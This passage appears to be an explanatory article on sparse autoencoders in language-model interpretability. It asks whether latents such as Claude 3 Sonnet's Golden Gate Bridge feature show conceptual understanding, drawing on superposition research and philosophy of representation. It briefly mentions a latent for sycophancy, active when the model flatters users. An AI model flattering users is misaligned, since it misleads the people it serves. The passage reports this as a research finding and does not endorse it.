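# Sparse features in neural networks as evidence that a model understands concepts

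## What sparse features are, and what is inferred from them

A sparse feature is a component of a neural network's internal state that is inactive on most inputs and active on a few. Researchers find these components by splitting the network's internal numbers into a very large set of parts. Many of these parts respond to something a person can name, such as a city, a bug in a program, or the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of this work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by what its internal parts do. One might conclude from these results that a model with a component for the Golden Gate Bridge understands what the bridge is.

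### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called an activation, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. In some layers, the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and researchers call these entries neurons.

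A few neurons stand for one thing, such as those in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves and apparently nothing else. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so an observer can infer very little from knowing that it is active.

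The usual way out is to look for directions instead of neurons. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the entries of the activation, and a neuron is only the special case in which the pattern has a single entry. The idea has an old motivating example in word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language software represents words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, build on such results and treat an activation as a sum:

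x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Here x is the activation, each f is the direction of one feature, and each a is how strongly that feature is present. "Sparse" means that almost all the a's are zero on any given token. A sentence about a suspension bridge needs the directions for bridges and perhaps for San Francisco, but not those for immunology or Python syntax. The equation holds only approximately in real networks, and not every feature fits it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points to interpretable features whose geometry is more complicated than a single direction.

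The formula allows n to exceed the number of dimensions. When a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so some of them overlap. This overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. Sparsity keeps interference low because features that are rarely active are rarely active at the same time.

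*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, works through the smallest possible case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share one number, h = A − B. If h is positive, A is on; if it is negative, B is on. This rule fails only when both are on, because h is then 0 and both are read as off. If each feature is on one time in twenty, independently, this happens once in 400 inputs, and the rule recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. A purely linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. Storing two features in one number with little error therefore depends on the features being rare and on a nonlinear step that filters out the interference.

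Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn in training to store more features than it has dimensions. They gave a tiny network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. With dense features, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Spaces with many dimensions can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. The experiments used toy networks and synthetic data, though, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

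Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular features are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues found another route when they tried to build models without superposition. Suppose one on-off neuron must help predict the next token, and four equally common situations each call for a different token. If the neuron responds to one situation, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that responds to two. Polysemantic neurons are a reason to stop interpreting neurons one by one, but people sometimes overrate them as evidence that a particular layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

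### Features and latents

Researchers estimate the directions from a large collection of activations, using a method called a sparse autoencoder. It produces a dictionary, which is a set of directions with a rule for how active each one is on a given input. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, while a feature is something the model itself encodes. A latent may match a feature, a fragment of one, or nothing in particular.

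Papers use "feature" and "latent" inconsistently. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) distinguishes them in the way just described, and the glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) defines a latent as something the autoencoder has learned "rather than a feature of the data". But *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders for discovery, calls the activation of a single latent a feature, as does the best-known study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024). The sentence "we found a feature for X" can therefore refer to either, though it almost always refers to a latent.

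Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes on the same layer of the same model. The smallest, with about a million latents, had one for San Francisco. The dictionary with four million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven, each with a narrower meaning. How finely San Francisco is divided therefore depends partly on the dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, accordingly warns against assuming that a sparse autoencoder reveals "the" unique set of features.

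"Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues loosely define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and concede that this is slightly circular. They also considered two other definitions. Counting any function of the input as a feature would admit arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only properties a human can understand would exclude some that a network could well learn first, such as a regularity in chemistry that no human has grasped yet. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They take the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that features have some existence beyond the individual model.

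### From the visual cortex to language models

The mathematics came from neuroscience, where Horace Barlow had proposed that sensory neurons represent the world accurately with as few of them active at a time as possible. In 1996 Olshausen and Field applied a similar principle to learning from photographs of natural scenes, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. According to *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, a network that had to reconstruct the images with sparse activity developed units resembling the simple cells of the primary visual cortex, which respond to local, oriented patterns such as edges. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined codes with more components than the input has dimensions, as in superposition. In this early work, the neurons were the sparse causes that explained the images. Templeton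 and colleagues note that interpretability researchers instead treat the neurons' activity as the data and the features as its hidden causes. In 2023 Bricken's group and another led by Cunningham showed that sparse autoencoders could extract interpretable latents from language models. Bricken and colleagues used a model with one layer and 512 neurons, and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 latents, including latents for Arabic script and for DNA sequences. It wasn't known until May 2024 whether the method would work on a commercial model.

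### The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of latents on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model, released in March 2024. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they reproduced at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest dictionary, latent 31,164,353 responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

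The latent's strongest activations in English text were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The team then fed the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In every case, this latent had the highest average activation. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. A detector for the English words "Golden Gate Bridge" would not have responded in either case, which is much of why the result impressed people.

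Templeton and colleagues measured the latent's specificity, meaning how reliably the bridge is present when the latent is active. They had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, score about 1,000 of the latent's activations against a written rubric. It rated all the strong activations highly consistent with the label. Weaker activations more often involved other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The team lists several possible causes, including that activation strength encodes the model's confidence, that the dictionary separates features poorly, and that the label is slightly wrong. They chose this latent and three others for the test because their meanings looked straightforward, so the scores do not describe a typical latent.

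The opposite measure, sensitivity, is how often the latent is active when the text is about the bridge. The team's only evidence on this was the Wikipedia sentences, and they said they had no rigorous measurement. Other latents respond to the bridge too. The five most active latents on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" also included one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks like Machu Picchu and Times Square.

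The latent became famous through an experiment in which the team clamped its activation at ten times the highest value observed on the dictionary's training text, at every token, and let the remaining layers run as usual. This is a form of steering, and what it proves about the model's own use of a feature is a separate question. The model normally answered the question "what is your physical form?" by saying that it was an AI model and had none, according to Anthropic's announcement of the research. With the latent clamped, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself". Interesting results typically required values outside the observed range, but values around a hundred times the observed maximum typically reduced the output to nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

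The public could also try a demonstration model for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Anthropic had changed the model's internal activations directly, and stressed that it had neither instructed the model to play a bridge nor retrained it.

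### From a latent to understanding

Anthropic has drawn conclusions about the model's mind from such findings. Its undated information sheet, *Unlocking AI understanding*, describes a map of latents related to inner conflict and concludes that "the model understands the concepts of 'hesitation detection' and 'competing tradeoffs'". Templeton and colleagues are more careful but also write of understanding. They expected a model of Sonnet's size to contain features "demonstrating depth and clarity of understanding", and they interpreted one steering result as a sign of a deep connection between a latent for code errors and the model's understanding of bugs.

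The inference is that if a latent responds to X, the model understands X. The evidence that a latent responds to X can be very good, as it is for strong activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, but it doesn't establish that the model understands X. A system could map every name and picture of the bridge to one direction and still not know that the bridge crosses water, or that nobody can drive over it in Chicago. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying, and Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that finding the model's representations "doesn't tell us how it uses them".

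The lack of a latent for something is also poor evidence that the model doesn't know about it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, yet the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from a property that some decoder can read out of the activation up to an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. Evidence for one level does not automatically support another. Inferring understanding from a latent spans several levels, so the inference has to be made in steps. The first step is to define "understands" precisely enough to test. The second is to examine the methods that extract latents, along with the popular argument that removing redundant structure reveals something deeper. The next checks are whether the direction exists in the model or only in the dictionary, whether the label fits,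 and whether training produced the feature. Training's role needs checking because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) often found similar interpretability scores for trained networks and networks with random weights. If the latent passes these checks, the next questions are whether the model uses the feature and whether the finding holds on kinds of input that played no part in it. Comparing the feature with how the model applies the concept is worthwhile only after that.

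## What it would mean for a model to understand a concept

Saying that a model understands a concept can mean at least four things: the model carries information about the concept, represents it, uses that representation, or connects the concept with others in the right way. These conditions get stronger in roughly that order. Some simple devices satisfy one condition but not the next.

A system carries information about something if an observer can learn about that thing from the system's state. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but nobody would say the tree knows how old it is. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), a philosophy paper that uses this example, notes that such information is everywhere in the physical world because it only requires that two things vary together in a lawful way. A state can therefore share a lot of information with part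 of the environment without representing it.

A representation stands for something and can be wrong about it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses this possibility of error to distinguish representation from information, which is always true. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and if a drought year leaves no ring, the person counting them makes the mistake. A thermometer's function is to show the temperature, so it is wrong if it sticks at 20 degrees in a freezing room. It represents the temperature in this sense, but it does not use the reading for anything.

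A thermostat uses its temperature reading, since it turns the heating on when the reading falls too low. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is willing to say that a thermostat represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another. A person with the concept of temperature can also integrate it with other knowledge, inferring from "it is below zero" that the pond may have frozen or that they should take a coat, which a thermostat can't do. Integration comes in degrees, since plenty of people who would take a coat couldn't say how temperature relates to the motion of molecules.

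Representation and use are harder to separate in a neural network than in a thermometer. A thermometer represents the temperature to the person who reads it, but inside a network only later layers can read a state. Many philosophers therefore hold that a state doesn't represent anything if nothing downstream reads it. It is still useful to distinguish the claim that a model represents a concept from the claim that it uses the concept, because different experiments test them. A researcher who decodes a concept from an activation may have found information that the network doesn't use, just as a person can learn a tree's age from its rings even though the tree doesn't use that information.

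### Harding's three criteria

Machine-learning researchers call almost any internal state of a network a "representation". In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) wants to use the word more strictly, as cognitive scientists do when they explain a system's behaviour by what it represents. She proposes three criteria: the activations must carry information about a property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding took these criteria from existing philosophical theories, and her own contribution is to turn each one into an experiment. She regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

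For information, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between a property Z and the activations h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(Z | h) directly for a large network, but a probe gives an upper bound. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a property from activations, and its expected prediction loss can't be lower than H(Z | h). If half the words in a test are nouns, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about whether a word is a noun. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence, because a better probe might succeed.

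If the model uses the information, removing it should make the model do worse, but it is hard to remove only that information. Harding requires the intervention to make every successful probe for the property less certain, counting only probes that plausibly stand in for how later layers read the activation. Probes for all other properties should give roughly the same answers as before. She illustrates the second requirement with BERT, an older language model from Google, filling the gap in "The man with the children … at us", where the correct verb is "waves", not "wave". Suppose a researcher erases the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT loses its preference for "waves". This suggests that BERT was using that information, but if the edit also damaged BERT's representation of the sentence's structure, that damage could explain the failure just as well.

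To test for misrepresentation, researchers repair an activation instead of damaging it. In a hypothetical example, BERT has been trained to judge grammar and rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. Pushing the activation towards "noun", with everything else held constant, should then lead BERT to accept the sentence. The original activation would misrepresent the word only if BERT's activations distinguished nouns from verbs in general. If they didn't, BERT would not be representing that property at all.

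Harding's tests are idealised, because no one can check every plausible probe or every other property. She also leaves open exactly which probes count as plausible. Real experiments only approximate her tests, some much better than others.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts the information criterion and a version of the use criterion but rejects the misrepresentation criterion. If a map of Toronto shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly, a driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map. A driver who holds a perfect map the wrong way round gets lost. So a map's accuracy doesn't by itself explain whether the driver succeeds or fails. That seems right, but it still allows a weaker form of Harding's criterion, because the bad map shows the side streets incorrectly, and only something that represents streets could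 do that. Chalmers similarly holds that any adequate theory of representation has to allow for error, but he doubts that the possibility of error helps determine what a particular state represents.

Yetman's other disagreement with Harding matters more in practice. Harding judges a representation relative to one task, while Yetman thinks it should support behaviour across the whole range of tasks where its subject matters, and should still do so when circumstances change slightly. A map of Toronto should help with any route through the city, not only the walk from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. The map also carries information about what ink the printer had in stock, but nobody uses that to navigate, so the map doesn't represent it. By this standard, a Golden Gate Bridge latent that affected the answer to only one question about San Francisco would be a poor candidate for representing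 the bridge, even if it passed all of Harding's tests on that question.

### When a feature counts as a concept

Yetman deliberately takes no position on whether a model's representations amount to concepts or understanding, but Beckmann and Queloz (2025) do in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers by what a model connects. In conceptual understanding, a single feature connects the many appearances of one thing, such as the different names, descriptions and pictures of a bridge. In state-of-the-world understanding, the model connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track as facts change. In principled understanding, the model replaces memorised facts with a compact rule that yields them. This seems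 to happen in grokking, where a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly starts to generalise.

Beckmann and Queloz would accept a feature as evidence for the conceptual tier if it responds to a thing in its various forms, responds most strongly only to that thing, and affects what the model writes. One feature they cite responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the typed face ":)", and to lines of graphics code that draw eyes.

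Beckmann and Queloz add the causal requirement to meet an objection. Any model that gets good at predicting data from a complicated process will develop internal variables that correlate with the variables of that process, because doing so compresses the data efficiently. So a latent that correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge is roughly what one should expect, even if nothing in the model is about the bridge. They reply that the latent is more than a correlate, because amplifying it made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge, and they conclude that the model has acquired a "functional analogue" of conceptual understanding.

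The reply is only partly successful. Amplifying a direction shows that later layers can respond to it, but Harding's removal test would measure whether they rely on it at ordinary strength. Steering also gives only partial evidence for another condition Harding discusses, that a concept can be applied incorrectly. The steered model certainly misapplied something when it described itself as a bridge, but the researchers had forced the mistake on it.

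Conceptual understanding in this sense is also narrow, since knowing what a bridge is for belongs to the other tiers. Anyone who takes "understands" to mean more than recognition will disagree with Beckmann and Queloz about the word, even if they agree about the experiments. Their framework is more useful when applied to single tasks. They expect a model to contain both shallow word statistics and more sophisticated mechanisms, so researchers need to find out which of these produced a given answer.

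Chalmers raises a different doubt, that not every interpretable feature is a concept in the philosopher's sense. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet for sycophancy, which is active when the model flatters the user. But a person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept, so the latent might correspond to a trait or a disposition. Another latent, for unsafe code, might correspond to the whole proposition that this code is unsafe, and others might register the model's uncertainty. We can't tell from a label such as "sycophancy" which of these a latent represents.

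A complete list of the concepts active in a model would not show which propositions the model represents or what attitudes it has to them. Chalmers points out that "kill" and "humans" are both active whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because a system that believes a war has started differs from one that has a war as its goal. Philosophers call states such as belief and desire propositional attitudes, and Chalmers wants researchers to build systems that log them. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win. The loose sense of "propositional attitude" that he recommends for AI doesn't require a mind and applies even to a thermostat.

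Chalmers would accept evidence that combines what causes a state with what the state goes on to cause. His best example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether there was a black piece on a square such as e4. When they altered the activations to indicate a white piece there, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. The state has content that can be true or false, and it affects the network's moves. Chalmers thinks sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts than to finding propositions such as "there is a black piece on e4".

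Chalmers also notes that the two kinds of evidence don't work equally well for all concepts. A state's correlations are a good guide to its content in perception, but a poor one for addition or democracy, where the content depends a good deal on the inferences someone draws. So even if there were a convincing argument that a latent represents a bridge, which can be photographed, the same argument wouldn't work for a latent labeled "democracy".

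### Whether one latent can be enough

Beckmann and Queloz treat a concept as something that one direction can represent. Holists about meaning would object, because they think a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, since a word's position in a model's space matters only because of which other words lie nearby.

Sparse autoencoders suggest that a word's meaning may be a sum of features, which Grindrod (2026) calls the feature composition view. The meaning of "king", for example, might include features such as masculine, royal, leader and head of family. The meaning of "toy lion" might be that of "lion" with ferocious and large removed and cuddly added. Grindrod defends holism against this view in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*.

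The autoencoder's ability to rebuild each activation by adding latents together doesn't show that the latents are parts of meaning. Grindrod compares this to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips would be interchangeable, and one could rebuild every word from a stock of them, but studying the strips would teach us about printing, not about what the words mean. People can make sense of many latents, which is better evidence for the view, so Grindrod looks at what those latents are.

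One test case is the word "growing" in the fourth sentence of *Moby Dick*, where Ishmael finds himself "growing grim about the mouth". In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, four latents contribute noticeably. The strongest responds to forms of the verb "grow", and the others respond to "-ing" endings, to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. Together they describe how the word functions in the sentence, but the "grow" latent supplies nearly all the meaning, so they hardly break "growing" down into simpler ideas. Grindrod also drew 25 latents at random from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their labels included references to salt, roofing materials, air conditioning and video compression standards, which don't look like the elements from which a language could build its other meanings.

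An older problem, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, supports the same conclusion. If "red" consists of "coloured" plus something else, it should be possible to take away "coloured" and keep the rest. But anything that picks out only red things already picks out only coloured things, so the remainder is enough to define "red" without "coloured". Features that come in degrees make this worse, because it is hard to say what "king" would mean with half as much royalty.

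Grindrod's evidence is limited to one word, "growing", in a one-layer model and a few small samples, mostly with labels that a language model wrote. Still, Grindrod chose "growing" as an unusually clean case, which should have favoured the opposing view. Grindrod draws the modest conclusion that latents are units of meaning alongside words, in the same network of similarities, rather than the material from which word meanings are made.

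Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to holism that two words can be close in one space and far apart in another, so someone has to say which space counts. Grindrod replies that two spaces agree about a word to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. A holist would accept similar evidence about a latent's neighbours and whether they recur in other spaces. If the holist is right, no study of the Golden Gate Bridge latent alone could show that a model has the concept. Fodor came to hold the opposite view, atomism, on which each concept has its content independently of the rest. On that view, one latent with the right connection to the bridge might be enough.

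The ability view of concepts doesn't depend on how a brain or a network stores them. It holds that having a concept means being able to do certain things with it, such as recognising instances, drawing inferences and combining it with other concepts. The philosopher Gareth Evans made combination a requirement, which he called the generality constraint. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that Greg is tall and that Maria is rich must also be able to think that Greg is rich and that Maria is tall. A creature that could think only the first two thoughts would have two separate responses, without a concept of Greg that it could use in other thoughts.

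Chalmers describes an experiment by Feng and colleagues that comes close to this. One probe picks out names in a model's activations, another picks out countries, and a third identifies which name goes with which country, so the researchers can read off, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. The third probe relies on the model giving a name and its country similar values in one part of its activation space. Because these values are separate from the ones that identify the name and the country, the same mechanism could in principle pair any name with any country, as Evans would require. However, the experiment covers only simple miniature worlds.

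Producing new combinations isn't sufficient, because the combinations must also have the right consequences. A phrase book with blanks offers "Greg is rich" as readily as "Greg is tall". Models can fall short on consequences. Chalmers discusses work by Meng and colleagues, who edited the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the change reached connected beliefs. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". It had taken on a fact about the tower without the matching fact about the city. The model is old and the editing method may partly explain the failure, but the result illustrates incomplete integration. Someone who holds the ability view would look for such failures first, and would regard a latent as at most a clue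 to how the model produces its behavior.

### The objection that text is not enough

Some critics deny that the states of a language model could be about bridges. John Searle argued for this kind of view in 1980 with the Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering Chinese messages, and the people outside believe he speaks Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. On his view, no discovery about latents could show that a model understands, because the man could carry out the network's calculations and still know no Chinese.

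In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked the narrower question of how symbols inside a machine could have meaning of their own, apart from how people interpret them. Someone who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese can look up any string of characters, but will find only more strings. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models seem to face the same difficulty, with lists of numbers in place of symbols.

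In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways. The octopus knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and replies to one castaway while posing as the other. It has no access to the coconuts or trees that the messages mention. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and what a speaker intends to communicate, and they think a system can't learn that relation from words alone.

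Bender and Koller also made a testable prediction: the octopus would be exposed when a castaway asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observed in 2023 that language models often answer such questions plausibly. Bender and Koller had also claimed that a model would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of prompts and responses to reply coherently to unfamiliar inputs. Yetman cites Othello-GPT as evidence against this. When researchers withheld a quarter of the game's possible continuations during training, 99.98% of the model's moves in ordinary games were still legal, compared with 99.99% with complete data. A stored table of positions could hardly produce that result. The evidence counts against these predictions but leaves the core of the argument intact, because one can imagine an octopus that is never caught and still ask whether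 its messages mean anything to it.

Many current models are trained on images as well as text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this alone answers Harnad's question. They point out that "grounding" has at least five senses. It can mean linking a representation to things in the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to common ground with another speaker, or to a store of facts. Only the link to the world, which they call referential grounding, answers the question. An internal picture of a dog is another representation, so connecting the word "dog" to it doesn't explain what makes the picture a picture of dogs.

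Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to history to explain how a network's internal states can represent things in the world. In biology, a heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood survived. Training also selects, since it keeps the internal states that improve the output and changes those that don't. As Beckmann and Queloz summarise the argument, this history can give a state the function of representing something, so that it counts as a mistake when the state is active for something else. The training text was written by people who dealt with real things, such as bridges, and this connects the model causally to the world. In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the argument particularly strong for models tuned with human feedback. This is plausible, because raters can reward an answer for being true, not just likely.

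What the state is about depends largely on what training selected it for. The Golden Gate Bridge latent might have the function of tracking the bridge, or only of tracking text about the bridge, and the two nearly always occur together in the training data. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem is still unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can be about things in the world, but they say explicitly that this is unlikely to be sufficient for understanding.

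Inspecting activations can't settle this dispute. Chalmers cites Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, in which the oceans hold a different liquid that looks just like water. People there use the word "water" for that liquid, although everything inside their heads might be the same as in ours. If content depends on surroundings, two networks with identical latents could refer to different things. Chalmers suggests that researchers can often make do with the part of the content that doesn't depend on surroundings, such as "the clear liquid around here". Researchers can test that part by experiment, but not reference. Each of the four claims needs a different check.

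| Claim | Check that would support it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A probe reads the concept correctly from the activations on new examples, and does much worse on a comparison network with random weights. | Whether anything in the model reads it too |
| Representation | On some inputs that the model gets wrong, the activations indicate the concept wrongly, and correcting them corrects the answer. | Whether the state refers to the thing itself or only to text about it |
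| Use | Removing the concept from the activations, and nothing else, makes the model worse at a range of tasks that involve it. | Whether the model can do more with the concept than those tasks require |
| Integration | The model combines the concept with others in new ways and draws the inferences that follow, in both directions where both hold. | Whether any such ability would satisfy Searle |

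## Extracting features with sparse autoencoders and related methods

All of these checks need a direction to test. Researchers can use a probe to find one for a concept they already have in mind if they have labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder provides thousands or millions of candidate directions without labels. It is a separate network, much simpler than the language model, with one wide hidden layer whose units are called latents. Researchers train it to reproduce the language model's activations with only a few latents active at a time.

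### From activations to latents

The researcher first runs the language model on a large body of text and records one layer's activation at each token. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations for their one-layer model, after finding that more data made the latents easier to interpret. Tokens from the same passage resemble each other, so it helps to mix passages. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took at most 512 tokens from each text they ran through Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model, and drew training batches at random from a pool of about 164,000. They also discarded tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of which were the first token of a text.

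The encoder turns each activation x into a much longer list z, with one number per latent:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

E holds one row of weights per latent, and b and c are constant offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is active only if its weighted sum is positive. Bricken and colleagues tried between 512 and 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

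x̂ = Dz + b

The columns of D are the directions in the dictionary, one per latent, and Dz adds them up in proportion to the latents' activations.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … )

The first part of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second part, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation of the latents, and the researcher sets its weight, λ. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without a penalty the autoencoder could reconstruct its input without separating anything meaningful. Two latents per neuron, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, would be enough to copy the activation perfectly, but the copy would be as hard to interpret as the original.

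Latents have no labels when training ends. A common way to label one, described by Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, is to collect the texts on which it is active and ask a language model what they have in common. The training loss has no term for concepts or for what later layers do with the activation. Bricken and colleagues point out that, because training did not use a latent's effects on the model's output, researchers can use those effects afterwards to check it.

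### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows what the encoder can and can't recover. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features along unit vectors f₁, f₂ and f₃, which are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is cos 120° = −½. Suppose training has gone perfectly, so the encoder and decoder use exactly these directions, with no offsets.

If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, then x = f₁. Projecting x onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the decoder returns f₁ exactly.

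If the first two features are active at strength 1, then x = f₁ + f₂. The projection onto f₁ is 1 − ½ = ½, the projection onto f₂ is also ½, and the projection onto f₃ is −1, which ReLU sets to zero. The right latents are active, but each is at ½ instead of 1, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. If all three features are active at strength 1, their directions cancel and x is zero, just as it is when none are active.

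Other weights wouldn't solve this, because no single layer with ReLU gives the correct strengths for every feature on its own and every pair. A slower method could find them by searching for the combination with the fewest active features that adds up to x, with no negative strengths. Here it would find the first two features at strength 1. Bricken and colleagues tried several such methods but preferred the autoencoder, because it can handle very large datasets and because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself can't extract. Much of a language model consists of layers built rather like the encoder, so those layers may also be unable to separate features that the encoder can't.

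### Ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty is easy to train with, but it penalises strong activations as well as numerous ones. For a single feature of strength a, an activation of z gives a loss of (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so every activation comes out too weak. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a shrinkage of about 25% in a dictionary with an L0 (the average number of latents active per token) of roughly 22. Halving the encoder's weights and doubling the decoder's also halves the penalty without changing the output, so developers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1.

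It would make more sense to penalise L0, the number of active latents, but L0 changes in jumps and ordinary training needs a loss that changes smoothly. Most of the later variants work around this problem.

TopK autoencoders drop the penalty. Instead, the encoder keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly and the remaining latents keep their full strength. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used this method to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). Its weakness is that every token gets the same k, regardless of how much there is to represent. In the plane, k = 1 works perfectly when one feature is active, but when two are active it discards one and triples the squared error, from 0.25 to 0.75.

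For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations overall, so one token can have more than k active latents and another fewer. This makes a latent's activity depend on which other tokens are in the batch. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) therefore replaces this selection after training with a fixed threshold, based on the smallest activations that were kept. When Zhuo and colleagues adapted BatchTopK to a dictionary covering all the layers of a model, this switch raised the share of variance left unexplained from 27.0% in training to 29.0% in use. They had estimated each latent's threshold only from batches in which it was active, which made the thresholds too high, especially for latents that were rarely active.

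Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, instead gave each latent a threshold θ that it learns in training:

JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

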